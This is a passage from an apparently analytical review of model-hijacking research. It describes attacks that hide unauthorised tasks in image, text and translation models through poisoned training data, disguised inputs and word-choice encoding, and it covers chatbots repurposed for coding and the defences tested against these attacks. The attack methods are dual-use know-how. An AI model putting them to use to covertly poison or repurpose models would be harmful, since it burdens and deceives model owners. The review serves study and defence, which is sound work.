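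Reducing the hijacking data had a small effect on easy tasks. With 30% of the usual amount, CAMH still had an exploitability ratio of about 98% on MNIST and over 85% on SVHN. But 30% of MNIST's training set is 18,000 digits, which is plenty for a simple task. Both tests also paired one collection of digits with another, so they don't show how much data an attacker would need for recognizing traffic signs or sorting photographs into a hundred classes.

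He and colleagues reduced only the hijacking data. Shi and colleagues halved CAMH's training data and found that CAMH harmed performance on the original task more than Chameleon did. They attribute this to Chameleon's use of the original dataset in training. But CAMH's outer loop also trains on that dataset, so the version they tested may not match the attack that He and colleagues describe.

A larger network, the 34-layer ResNet-34, helped most where CAMH had struggled. The exploitability ratio rose from 63.5% to 73.3% for traffic signs in an MNIST model, and from 65.4% to 69.7% for CIFAR-100 in a CIFAR-10 model. On two easier pairs, the ratio fell slightly. He and colleagues suggest that more parameters and layers let a network learn richer features. But they also trained ResNet-34 for 200 passes instead of 150 and added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training,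 and either change could have contributed to the results. They report satisfactory results with a third network, DenseNet-121.

### What remains when the remedies are removed

To find out how much the layer and the noise contribute, He and colleagues removed each one separately, then both together. The original task was MNIST and the hijacking task was SVHN. The table gives the exploitability ratios.

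| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither noise nor layer | 92.23% | 88.37% |
| Noise only | 93.60% | 91.55% |
| Layer only | 91.97% | 91.95% |
| Both | 94.67% | 93.28% |

On ResNet-18, the two remedies together raised the ratio by 2.4 points, equivalent to about 2.3 points of hijacking accuracy. The layer on its own made the result slightly worse there and improved it only on ResNet-34, although He and colleagues write that it improves performance when used alone. The combined gain was also larger on ResNet-34, at 4.9 points.

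They give one figure for each combination, with no error bars and no mention of repeated runs, so some of these differences could be chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that networks trained identically on CIFAR-10, apart from the random seed, could differ by more than a point in test accuracy. It attributes nearly all of this variation to the limited size of the test set. The range may differ on SVHN, but the layer's loss of a quarter of a point on ResNet-18 is weak evidence of a real effect. The gain from both remedies on ResNet-34 is much more likely to be real.

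The choice of datasets is a bigger problem than the lack of repeated runs. MNIST and SVHN have the same ten classes, the digits 0 to 9, so the experiment can't show whether the added layer overcomes class mismatch. Both tasks are digit recognition on different images, so a handwritten 7 and a 7 from a house number can share an output without conflict.

Ordinary training can handle this pair, and even a less similar one. *Universal representations* (2017) reports that MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 could share every layer of a convolutional network, including the output layer, with no loss of performance. A ratio of 92% with neither remedy is therefore about as expected, or even a little low.

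Of the three remedies, alternating training has no direct evidence in its favour, because the ablation does not test it. He and colleagues never compare it with mixing the two datasets in every batch or with putting a fixed weight on the hijacking loss. The original task did well in all four combinations tested, with camouflage ratios between 99.79% and 99.95%, but the simplest joint training might have done just as well.

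A more useful ablation would hide a traffic-sign task in an MNIST model, where the classes and the images both differ and there is a lot of accuracy to recover. An experimenter would have to keep the private layer, because ten outputs are too few for 43 sign classes, but could remove the noise and replace the alternating loops with mixed batches.

### Hijacking, or training on two tasks?

CAMH looks a lot like multi-task learning, a standard technique in which a network usually shares its hidden layers among several tasks and has a separate output layer for each. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces this arrangement back to 1993. *ATE-SG* (2023) calls the shared part a trunk and the separate parts branches, and proposes a training method that alternates between them. An engineer who trained such a network and removed one output layer before handing it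 over would have built something close to CAMH.

On this view, the attack succeeds mainly because He and colleagues assume an attacker who trains the model, and who can therefore teach it a second task openly with as much data as they like. High accuracy is unsurprising under those conditions. Ghorbel and colleagues treat free training on both tasks as the "upper bound" for hijacking, the best result a more limited attacker could hope for. Compared with Salem and colleagues' attack, CAMH makes it easier to fit the second task into the model but harder to get into a position to attack, because the attacker needs control of the training and access to the logits.

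But hijacking is defined by what happens to the model's owner, whether or not the training method is new. A company that deploys a CAMH model pays to run a task it doesn't know about and could be blamed for it. An inspector also wouldn't find a spare output layer in the released file, because the attacker keeps the 473 numbers that would reveal the traffic-sign task.

CAMH also differs from ordinary multi-task learning in what its second output layer takes as input. In a ResNet-18, that layer would normally take the network's 512 features, while CAMH's takes only the logits, of which there may be ten. He and colleagues show that so few logits can carry much of the information needed for a second task. They don't compare CAMH's layer with one that takes all the features of the same model, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-100 is due to having ten outputs and how much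 to making one network learn both tasks.

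## Do the same obstacles arise with text, sound and generative models?

Data mismatch is harder to overcome with text than with images because added noise doesn't work on a sentence. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can't make the word "horse" slightly more like "truck". Class mismatch is easier to overcome when the model writes text, because a sentence can carry far more information than a choice among ten classes.

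Sound is closer to images than to text, since a recording, like an image, is a list of numbers that an attacker can adjust gradually. The electrocardiogram models that Ghorbel and colleagues tested recognised speech only somewhat better than guessing. But their attack didn't adjust the recordings, so the result doesn't show how well an attack trained to alter the sound would work.

### Replacing words instead of adding noise

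Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, left the classifier unchanged and replaced every word or letter of the attacker's text with a word from the classifier's own vocabulary. The replacement at position i depends on the original token there and on two neighbours on each side:

hᵢ = Σⱼ θ[j, tᵢ₊₂₋ⱼ], summed over j = 0 to 4.

Here t is the attacker's text, and each entry of the table θ holds one score for each word the classifier accepts. Softmax turns the total hᵢ into probabilities for the replacement word, and training adjusts only θ.

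In one test, the original model sorted questions into six types, and the attacker wanted to use it to identify which language a surname came from. The attack turned "Ryoo" into "white sport substance animal All off". The model classified this as a question about an entity, which the label map matched to Korean. The table for this pair of tasks holds about 400,000 numbers (5 positions × 66 characters × 1,205 words).

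An attacker with the model's weights can train θ on blends of words, then sharpen the blends until each is nearly a single word. An attacker who sees only the predicted class can use reinforcement learning, which rewards replacements that lead to a right answer and penalises the rest. This attacker still has to know the model's vocabulary.

The table gives the range of accuracies across three kinds of network and several original tasks. Because the label map was one-to-one, the original task always had at least as many classes as the new one.

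| New task | Classes | With the model's weights | With predicted classes only | One-layer network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a surname | 5 | 97.0% to 99.7% | 81.0% to 93.5% | 71.5% |
| Type of question | 6 | 95.2% to 97.6% | 68.6% to 95.0% | 83.8% |
| Sentiment of Arabic tweets | 2 | 83.5% to 88.3% | 73.5% to 84.0% | 74.8% |

The one-layer network is about as simple as the replacement step, and Neekhara and colleagues conclude from its lower accuracy that the attack exploits what the original model had learned. Their tests on untrained networks weaken that argument. A convolutional network with random weights reached 93.1% on surnames and another reached 84.3% on tweets, so an attack can beat the one-layer network even when the original model has learned nothing. Training mattered in other cases. An LSTM, a network that reads text in sequence, scored 95.2%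 on question types after learning to classify surnames, but 28.2% with random weights. Badly scaled weights may explain some of that gap, as they did for untrained image networks.

### Turning a sentence into a picture

An attacker can also get around the fact that words can't change gradually by hijacking an image model. In 2021 work on cross-modal reprogramming, Neekhara and colleagues gave each word its own square of pixels and laid the squares out in reading order to form an image for a frozen ImageNet classifier. With squares 16 pixels wide, a square image 384 pixels wide holds 576 words (24 × 24). Because the colours of each square can change gradually, the attacker can train them much like a frame, using the classifier's weights.

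The table shows results for a ResNet-50. The "counting" column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only how often words or short word sequences occur (letters, for DNA).

| New task | Classes | Trained on ImageNet | Random weights | Counting | Best network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 2 | 93.3% | 68.5% | 92.9% | 95.9% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 85.6% | 81.1% | 88.5% | 90.0% |
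| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 89.9% | 82.4% | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 14 | 96.3% | 30.1% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| Splice junctions in DNA | 3 | 94.5% | 48.6% | 72.2% | 93.3% |
| DNA that wraps around a histone protein | 2 | 78.2% | 73.0% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Counting did better than the hijacked ResNet-50 on four of the six tasks, so an attacker would gain little by using someone else's image model for them. Splice junctions, which mark the boundaries between two kinds of region in a gene, are a better test because the order of the letters matters. There the hijacked model beat counting by 22 points and slightly outperformed the best network trained from scratch, which had only 2,700 examples to learn from. But an InceptionNet with random weights reached 91.2% on this task, compared with 95.1% after training on ImageNet, so much of the benefit may come from the network's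 structure rather than from what it learned from photographs.

The experiments also tested a hijacking task with more classes than the model had outputs. Neekhara and colleagues let the attacker see the probabilities of only three ImageNet classes and trained a linear layer to turn them into DBPedia's 14 topics. Accuracy was 83.2% with the ResNet-50 and 96.3% with a vision transformer. If the attacker saw only which of the three classes was predicted, accuracy could be at most 21.4% (3/14), assuming the topics were equally common. SnatchML did much worse with few scores, probably because it leaves the inputs unchanged, while this attack trains the mosaic to make the topics easier to tell apart. However, these models had learned to distinguish a thousand classes, and a model built for only three might have less useful features.

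Assembling a mosaic for 500 words took 0.2 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 2.2 milliseconds for a small text classifier. The attacker therefore does little of the computation, although counting words also takes little. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) later reprogrammed a vision transformer to infer social-media users' attributes, such as age and gender, from their posts, because labelled examples were scarce.

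### Hiding text in an image classifier's training data

Reprogramming needs a model that has already been trained. In *Vera Verto*, Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024) instead hid a text task in an image classifier by poisoning its training data, as Chameleon does for image tasks. Their encoding network, the *Blender*, merges a sentence and a photograph into a new image. BERT, a language model, turns the sentence into features, and a small network, the adapter, reshapes them. An encoder and a decoder then combine the result with the photograph.

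Training minimises the sum of two losses:

‖x_f − x_c‖² + ‖L(A(B(t))) − F(x_f)‖².

The first term keeps the fused image x_f close to the photograph x_c. In the second term, B(t) denotes BERT's features for the text t, A is the adapter, and F extracts features from the fused image using a public image network. Text features and image features have different sizes, so a trained linear layer, L, converts one to the other.

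This loss has a weakness that Chameleon's doesn't. In Chameleon, a fixed public network computes the features that the disguised image has to match, but here training also adjusts A and L, which produce the target. Since the photographs are paired with sentences at random, the total is lowest when L gives the same output for every sentence, unless the Blender memorises the pairs. If L did that, the images would contain no information about the text. The results show that this didn't happen, but nothing in the loss rewards keeping a one-star review distinct from a five-star one.

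Zhang and colleagues used two five-class text tasks, predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews and sorting Chinese news from Sogou by topic. The original tasks were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. The attacker added 5,000 fused images to each training set. The table gives results for a ResNet-18.

| Original task | Hijacking accuracy, Yelp | Hijacking accuracy, Sogou | Original-task accuracy, Yelp and Sogou | Poisoning rate |
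|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 65% | 94% | 99% and 99% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68% | 94% | 93% and 93% | 9.1% |
| STL-10 | 65% | 95% | 93% and 92% | 50% |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time. A separate text model did at most four points better on Yelp and about one point better on Sogou. Accuracy on the original task fell by less than two points. The poisoning rate for STL-10 is so high because its labelled training set has only 5,000 photographs.

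Disguising the text also seems to have protected the original task on STL-10. When the attacker used the adapter's noise-like output directly, accuracy on the photographs fell to 46% with Yelp and 33% with Sogou. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the attacker's share was much smaller, the undisguised version did almost as well as the Blender.

The hijacked model may perform little of the text task itself. Before making any images, the attacker fine-tunes BERT on the hijacking task, so BERT's features already separate the classes. The Blender encodes that information in an image, and the image classifier only has to decode it. Hijacking accuracy dropped sharply when Zhang and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning. They also hijacked a simple network that was only 53% accurate on its own task. They see this as a sign that low-capacity models are vulnerable too, but the attack could also have worked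 because BERT had already done the difficult part.

The attacker has to run BERT, a much larger network than ResNet-18, for every query. This undermines the case for parasitic computing, which Zhang and colleagues consider a greater threat with text because language models are expensive to build. Getting the owner blamed for an unwanted task is a more plausible motive.

*Vera Verto* doesn't solve class mismatch, since it requires the original task to have at least as many classes as the hijacking task. It also hides only text tasks in image models. Zhang and colleagues leave the reverse to future work and expect it to be much harder, because an attacker can't alter text in arbitrarily small steps.

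### Carrying the label in the wording

A translation model has no list of classes for an attacker to reuse. *Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack called Ditto, which encodes the answer to the attacker's task in the wording of the translation. This is possible because most sentences have several acceptable translations.

The attacker divides common words, such as articles and prepositions, into groups and assigns one group to each hijacking class. To hide a sentiment classifier in an English-to-German translator, the attacker translates film reviews with a public service, then edits each translation to include more words from the group assigned to the review's sentiment. The reviews and edited translations go into the owner's training data. Later, the attacker submits an unaltered review and checks which group's words dominate the translation.

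The reviews need no disguise because they are ordinary text to translate. After deployment the attacker only has to count words, so the owner's model itself performs the hidden task. The number of hijacking classes also no longer depends on n, but on how many groups the common words can be divided into. The German list has 232 words, which gives 116 words per class for two classes but only five per class for 43. Si and colleagues tested at most four classes, so how well the method scales is unknown.

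The table shows their results. BLEU and ROUGE-1 measure how much a model's text overlaps with a reference text, and higher is better. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Original task | Hijacking task | Classes | Hijacking accuracy | Separate model's accuracy | Quality on the original task, clean → hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 2 | 84.6% | 94.4% | BLEU 28.5 → 28.2 |
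| Translation | Tweet sentiment | 3 | 55.3% | 69.1% | BLEU 28.5 → 28.5 |
| Translation | News topics (AG News) | 4 | 93.3% | 95.1% | BLEU 28.5 → 29.0 |
| Translation | Whether a text answers a question | 2 | 82.3% | 92.0% | BLEU 28.5 → 28.8 |
| Summarising news | Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 2 | 89.7% | 94.4% | ROUGE-1 40.4 → 40.5 |
| Summarising news | Film-review sentiment (IMDB) | 2 | 92.7% | 95.5% | ROUGE-1 40.4 → 40.4 |
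| Continuing news text | Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 2 | 67.5% | 94.4% | Perplexity 12.66 → 14.05 |

Performance on the original tasks hardly dropped, except with the model that continues news text. Ditto also did worst on that model, perhaps because news text can continue in so many ways that the chosen words often don't appear.

Hijacking three tasks at once changed accuracy by less than two points on each. Those tests used a translation model with 4.5 million training pairs, a dataset easily large enough to accommodate a few small extra tasks.

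### The cost in translation quality

Ordinary users' translations stayed about as good as before. For the attacker's sentences, which were film reviews, Si and colleagues compared the model's translations with those of the public translation service. The BLEU score was 28.4 for the clean model and 28.3 for the hijacked one, which suggests that hiding the label had almost no effect on translation quality.

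That comparison is misleading because the hijacked model had also trained on edited versions of tens of thousands of the service's translations of similar sentences, which should have made its output more like the service's. With light editing, the score did rise, to 41.9, but hijacking accuracy was only 53%, little better than guessing. Heavier editing raised hijacking accuracy to 84.6% and brought the score back down to 28.3. The heaviest editing gave 88.8% accuracy and a score of 14.9. Carrying the label therefore seems to have lowered the score by at least 13 points, a drop hidden by the benefit of the extra training data.

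The edits can also be visible, as in the phrase "whom becomes an slave" in one film plot summary from the poisoned data. Si and colleagues argue that a few such mistakes wouldn't alarm an owner who collects text from the internet, where errors are common. But in the translation test with film reviews, the attack changed about 55% of the words in the attacker's translations.

The attacker needed many examples, though they were a small share of the data. The 63,450 film-review sentences made up about 1.4% of the translation model's training set. (The paper gives 0.0139%, which is a hundred times too low.) Using half of the sentences reduced hijacking accuracy from 84.6% to 75.8%, and using a tenth reduced it to 52.9%. The same 63,450 sentences would be about 18% of the training data for the summarisation model, which learned from only 287,113 articles.

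### When the model can already do the second task

General-purpose language models remove much of the original problem. Someone who wants one to sort reviews into 43 categories can list the categories in the request and read the answer. This needs no label map or poisoned data and leaves the model's weights unchanged. This second task is unauthorised only because the owner deployed the model for something else, such as taking food orders.

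In 2026, developers turned Chipotle's chatbot into a coding tool. The tool's creator told Gizmodo it started as a joke, but also invited others to build similar tools on other companies' assistants. Customers were also using Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, for coding, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), and as of March Amazon had not stopped them.

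CX Foundation thought Chipotle had risked spending significant sums on computing, but the law professor whom Gizmodo interviewed did not. Neither account gives a figure. *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), a CIO.com report, warns that freeloading can raise a company's bills and make it harder to tell whether an assistant is worth the money. It also describes "denial of wallet" attacks, which flood a pay-per-use service with expensive requests. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), a Computerworld opinion piece, suggests that companies might do best to ignore the freeloaders and concentrate on serving customers. That seems reasonable for a few coding questions, but less so for a public tool that could send an assistant many programmers' work.

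The legal position is also unsettled. A lawyer told Gizmodo that using a free public assistant this way was unlikely to count as criminal hacking, and compared it to taking too many free samples in a shop. Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use, but would struggle to show how much it lost. The law professor saw more legal risk in encouraging others to copy the tool.

Owners may also be responsible for what their assistants write. CX Foundation mentions a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that was no longer available. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and lost. The customer hadn't repurposed the chatbot, but the case shows that owners may not be able to avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

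The largest reported losses come from stolen access. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that Google's threat researchers and its security firm Mandiant found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Fraudsters also open new accounts to use computing they don't intend to pay for. Roberts (2026), in *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking...*, reports that the head of the payments company Stripe said they account for one in six new sign-ups at AI companies.

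Poisoning could still be useful to someone who wants to hide the second task. Chipotle could find computer code in its assistant's replies, but the operator of a translator hijacked with Ditto would see only film reviews and slightly odd German translations in its records.

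## What protects a model from being put to another use?

No single defence stops every kind of hijacking, because the attacks depend on different kinds of access. A service that hides its scores can block SnatchML, for example, but not an attacker who has poisoned the training data. Most defences that researchers have measured either greatly reduced accuracy on the original task or worked only under favourable conditions. None of the papers that tried a defence against hijacking or reprogramming tested it against an attacker who knew about it and adapted.

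### Returning only the predicted class

An owner can return only the name of the top class. This needs no retraining and leaves original-task accuracy unchanged. It also restores the n/m limit for an attacker who sends one query per input. CAMH reached 40% on CIFAR-100 using a CIFAR-10 model's logits, but this limit would hold it to 10%.

Hiding scores has no effect when the hijacking task has no more classes than the model. The simplest attack and Chameleon need only the class name, and HijackFL uses scores only when the answers to its different patterns conflict. It also doesn't stop a hijacker who owns the model, since the owner can read everything the model computes.

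Returning only the class name deprives honest users of the confidence scores. A clinic might want a doctor to look at any scan for which the model's top answer has a probability of only 55%, but it couldn't identify those scans from the class name alone. An owner could give scores only to customers who need them, which would reduce the number of possible attackers but not eliminate the risk.

### Making the model smaller

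Ghorbel and colleagues suspected that spare capacity makes models easier to hijack, so they tried removing it. For each network, they tested 14 widths, from 0.1 to 0.75 times the usual number of channels, and chose one that balanced the loss on the original task against the number of parameters. The table shows accuracy before and after narrowing the networks. The original task was recognising emotions in the first six rows and diagnosing chest X-rays in the last three.

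| Hijacking task | Network | Width | Original task | SnatchML, logits | SnatchML, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK+ identities | Small CNN | 0.5× | 96.7% → 94.1% | 29.8% → 24.4% | 32.9% → 32.0% |
| CK+ identities | ResNet-9 | 0.1× | 93.7% → 93.5% | 25.7% → 21.7% | 29.3% → 29.4% |
| CK+ identities | MobileNet | 0.45× | 93.9% → 91.5% | 14.8% → 14.3% | 17.6% → 16.3% |
| Olivetti faces | Small CNN | 0.5× | 96.7% → 94.1% | 31.9% → 28.9% | 56.4% → 52.3% |
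| Olivetti faces | ResNet-9 | 0.1× | 93.7% → 93.5% | 23.2% → 14.4% | 47.9% → 35.9% |
| Olivetti faces | MobileNet | 0.45× | 93.9% → 91.5% | 7.4% → 7.0% | 7.6% → 6.6% |
| Type of pneumonia | Small CNN | 0.1× | 77.6% → 76.4% | 54.4% → 56.4% | 78.7% → 75.9% |
| Type of pneumonia | ResNet-9 | 0.1× | 85.3% → 85.1% | 76.4% → 54.1% | 78.7% → 75.6% |
| Type of pneumonia | MobileNet | 0.1× | 80.1% → 78.0% | 54.4% → 48.2% | 75.1% → 63.3% |

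Compression lowered accuracy on the original task by at most 2.6 points, but it usually did little to stop the hijacking. It worked best on ResNet-9, whose logits became much less useful for two of the three tasks while its accuracy on the original task fell by 0.2 points.

When a ResNet-9 was narrowed to a tenth of its usual width, its features still identified people in CK+ as well as before. A network this narrow keeps only about 1% of its weights, because the number of weights between two layers depends on the width of both. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that spare capacity is the main reason a model can be put to another use. Ghorbel and colleagues suggest that on small datasets such as CK+, the fine details a model needs to recognize emotions also identify people, so removing them would damage the original task.

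### Training against a named second task

If the owner can guess what an attacker would want, they can train the model to be bad at it. Ghorbel and colleagues call their version *meta-unlearning*. It alternates between a step that lowers the loss on the original task and a much smaller step that raises the loss on the unwanted one. (The algorithm as printed never applies the first step to the weights it keeps. Such a model would not have learned its original task, so the experiments presumably did apply it.)

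They tested two attackers. One was SnatchML, which compares distances between logits. The other trained a separate neural network on the hijacking data.

| Original task | Hijacking task | Network | Original-task accuracy | Trained attacker | SnatchML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Identity | Small CNN | 94% → 67% | 84% → 12% | 29% → 33% |
| Emotion | Identity | ResNet-9 | 95% → 62% | 41% → 11% | 21% → 27% |
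| Emotion | Identity | MobileNet | 93% → 77% | 65% → 50% | 24% → 23% |
| Gender | Ethnicity | Small CNN | 87% → 65% | 51% → 15% | 29% → 27% |
| Gender | Ethnicity | ResNet-9 | 88% → 76% | 44% → 16% | 28% → 32% |
| Gender | Ethnicity | MobileNet | 85% → 67% | 46% → 45% | 29% → 30% |

Few owners would accept an emotion model whose accuracy had dropped from 94% to 67%. The protection is also doubtful. The trained attacker's accuracy on identities fell to 12%, but SnatchML still identified a third of the people from the same model's logits, which therefore still contained identity information. A better-trained network should have been able to recover at least as much, so the 12% probably reflects how poorly the attacker's network handled the altered outputs.

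On chest X-rays, unlearning barely changed any of the results for ResNet-9. For the small CNN, it lowered original-task accuracy from 80.3% to 62.5% and raised SnatchML's accuracy from 54.3% to 62.0%.

### Resisting fine-tuning

An attacker who has a copy of the weights can fine-tune them for another task. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, tried to prevent this by rehearsing the attack during training. Their method simulates up to 50 steps of fine-tuning on a restricted task, measures how well the result performs, and adjusts the starting weights to make it perform worse. In between, it trains on the original task as usual. The objective is to minimise

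−L_restricted(φ(θ)) + μ L_orig(θ),

where φ(θ) is the weights after the simulated fine-tuning and μ sets how much the original task counts.

Maximising an ordinary loss makes training unstable. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct class, the loss −log p has a gradient of size 1 − p with respect to that class's logit, so the gradient is largest when the model is already failing completely. Deng and colleagues instead minimise −log(1 − p), whose gradient has size p and shrinks as the model gets worse. Another version trains the model to give every class the same probability on the restricted data. That would suppress every task on those images, so it couldn't stop an emotion model from being reused to identify people, because both tasks use the same faces.

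In the main test, the original task was ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and the restricted task was CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning all its weights for 20 passes, an unprotected model classified about 85% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The protected model reached between 13% and 15%, while a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%. Protection lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 96.2%.

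Deng and colleagues assumed that an attacker knows about the protection, SOPHON, and can choose any fine-tuning strategy. SOPHON held against the several fine-tuning methods and optimisers they tried. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) reports much worse results in a benchmark that used a smaller network, VGG-13, and paired CIFAR-10 with STL-10. There, SOPHON lowered original-task accuracy from 88.2% to 69.5%. Fine-tuning all the weights on a tenth of the restricted data then brought restricted-task accuracy back up to between 68.5% and 72.9%.

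Part of the difference may come from the datasets. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain nearly the same kinds of object, so a network can't easily recognise one collection while failing on the other. But Hong and colleagues found that none of the five methods they tested fully resisted fine-tuning on the restricted data. The methods also lowered performance on the original task by between 4.0 and 13.4 points, averaged over nine groups of datasets.

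Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four methods of this general kind, two of them on image classifiers. The methods lost much of their protection when the attacker did something the defender hadn't anticipated. BECON, a newer method from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

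Even if they worked perfectly, these methods would protect a finished model only against later training, so they wouldn't stop an attacker whose examples were in the training data from the start. The owner also has to name the restricted task and collect examples of it.

### Adding noise to training

*Differentially private* training limits how much any one example can affect a model. At each step, it caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. With a privacy budget of ε, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. That factor is 1.65 for ε = 0.5 and about 3,000 for ε = 8.

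Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the poisoned synthetic images of their Osmosis Distillation attack, using six budgets from 0.5 to 16. Under the strictest budgets, accuracy on both tasks fell to about chance. It began to recover at a budget of 4, and at 8 it was close to its level without the defence on both tasks. No budget they tried removed the hijacking task while keeping the original one.

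One probable reason is that the guarantee covers only single examples. For a group of k examples, the factor grows from e^ε to e^(kε). With 500 poisoned images and a privacy budget ε of 0.5, that is e^250, which is no limit in practice. Every synthetic image in this attack also carries both tasks, so noise that obscures one task obscures the other. Private training might work better against a few disguised images among many ordinary photographs, but Shi and colleagues didn't test that case.

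### Changing the model from query to query

A reprogramming attacker trains an input pattern to suit one fixed set of weights. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) varies the weights by replacing two parts of a CIFAR-10 network with up to 30 interchangeable versions each, trained so that any combination works. Each query runs through one randomly chosen version of each part, so the attacker's pattern has to work on all of up to 900 combinations.

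Without protection, the network classified up to 95.07% of MNIST digits correctly after reprogramming. Reaching that accuracy required a trained layer that rewrote each digit image, because the frame that Elsayed and colleagues used worked poorly on such a small model. With random switching, reprogramming accuracy was much lower, while original-task accuracy fell only from 79.17% to 78.69%.

Switching randomly among versions of the weights reduces accuracy only slightly, but the owner has to train and store many versions. Wang and colleagues tested this defence against attackers who knew about the switching, but those attackers were trying to make the model misclassify photographs. Nobody has shown that the defence would work against an informed attacker who wanted to reprogram the model.

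### Checking queries for signs of hijacking

HijackFL sends each image once for every pattern, and the model should assign all but one of these queries to HijackFL's reserved class. Li and colleagues built a detector for this behavior. It computes a typical set of features for each original class, then checks whether exactly one query in a group is much farther than the others from one of these sets.

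The second defence tested was *feature squeezing*, an existing defence against manipulated images. It removes fine detail from each input and compares the model's predictions before and after. A large change suggests that the original prediction relied on an artificial pattern, so the service rejects the input. The table shows results for both defences on a ResNet-18. For squeezing, the first figure in each cell is original-task accuracy and the second is hijacking accuracy.

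| Original and hijacking tasks | Hijacking, no defence | Hijacking, group check | Squeezing, strict | Squeezing, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MNIST | 92.75% | 11.64% | 57.4%, 12.2% | 86.4%, 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, GTSRB | 75.45% | 11.58% | 57.8%, 12.7% | 86.3%, 71.3% |
| TinyImageNet-100, MNIST | 79.84% | 10.73% | 23.9%, 11.8% | 49.7%, 57.7% |
| TinyImageNet-100, GTSRB | 67.33% | 10.41% | 24.0%, 12.1% | 49.7%, 55.4% |

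The group check reduced the accuracy of hijacking to the level of guessing in every case, but the test gave it sets of related queries that were already grouped together. A real service would first have to find them among everyone else's queries, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They report no effect on the original task because the check applies only to groups of hijacking queries. But it might also flag an honest customer who submitted eight photographs of trucks and one of a horse, so its rate of false alarms matters.

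With squeezing, the strict threshold stopped the hijacking but lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by about 30 points, because the service rejected so many genuine photographs. The lenient threshold reduced accuracy only slightly but did little to stop the attack. Li and colleagues tried only these two thresholds, which they chose to be far apart, so one in between might offer a better compromise.

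Shi and colleagues tested whether STRIP, a backdoor detector, could catch the Osmosis Distillation attack. STRIP blends each input with other images and measures how much the predictions vary. A backdoor trigger tends to force the same prediction whatever the image, so unusually steady predictions suggest a backdoor. Osmosis Distillation has no trigger, and blending disrupts the fine detail that carries its hidden task. The predictions varied about as much as they did for ordinary inputs, so STRIP missed the attack.

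### Remembering earlier queries

An attacker who has to train a frame through queries alone must send many nearly identical queries. Zheng and colleagues (2022) used a *stateful* detector, which remembers what each account has sent. A small network turns each image into 256 numbers, and the detector calculates the new query's average distance from the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the average is too small, the detector blocks the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs arriving in random order.

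The detector can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries, because it clears its memory after each alarm. On two medical hijacking tasks, it raised 83% to 97% of the possible alarms. In one test, 110,400 queries set off 1,810 alarms, so the attacker would have needed about 1,800 accounts. When the attacker had done most of the preparation on a different model, the rate fell to between 68% and 89%. The attack then needed far fewer queries and set off 73 to 461 alarms.

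The paper may understate how many queries the attacker needs. Its figure of 110,400 equals 46 for each of the 2,400 test images, but the set-up describes ten passes over 3,000 training images, which would take 1.38 million queries at that rate.

The detector doesn't change the model, so it affects honest users only through false alarms. These could be much more common than 0.1% on a service whose customers send similar pictures, such as successive frames from a security camera. Zheng and colleagues also assumed unlimited memory and didn't test an attacker who knew about the detector. SnatchML has no preparation stage to detect, and HijackFL's takes place on the attacker's own copy of the model.

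*D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent detector that looks for unusual data instead of repetition. It models the features of each class as a normal distribution, measures how far an account's queries depart from it, and gives suspicious accounts randomised answers. It works even when the service returns only class names, and it had little effect on honest users in their tests. They built it to stop people from copying a model through its answers, so its performance against hijacking is unknown. It might flag an account that sends handwritten digits to an animal classifier, but faces sent to an emotion model would look normal.

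### Checking where data and weights come from

Poisoning and CAMH both depend on the owner accepting data or a model from someone untrustworthy. Owners can reduce that risk by recording where each part of a training set came from, inspecting samples with their labels, and getting weights from suppliers they have reason to trust. Shi and colleagues also warn about synthetic datasets from third parties. These checks don't affect original-task accuracy directly, but an owner who rejects doubtful data may have less to train on.

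An owner who has accepted a suspect model can retrain it on trusted data. Researchers have not tested this on CAMH, but later updates from honest participants erased the poisoning in federated learning, and mixing in enough real photographs weakened Osmosis Distillation. Retraining requires a good supply of trusted data, which owners who outsource training or download small synthetic datasets may not have.

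Origin checks can't stop attacks that leave training alone, such as HijackFL and SnatchML.

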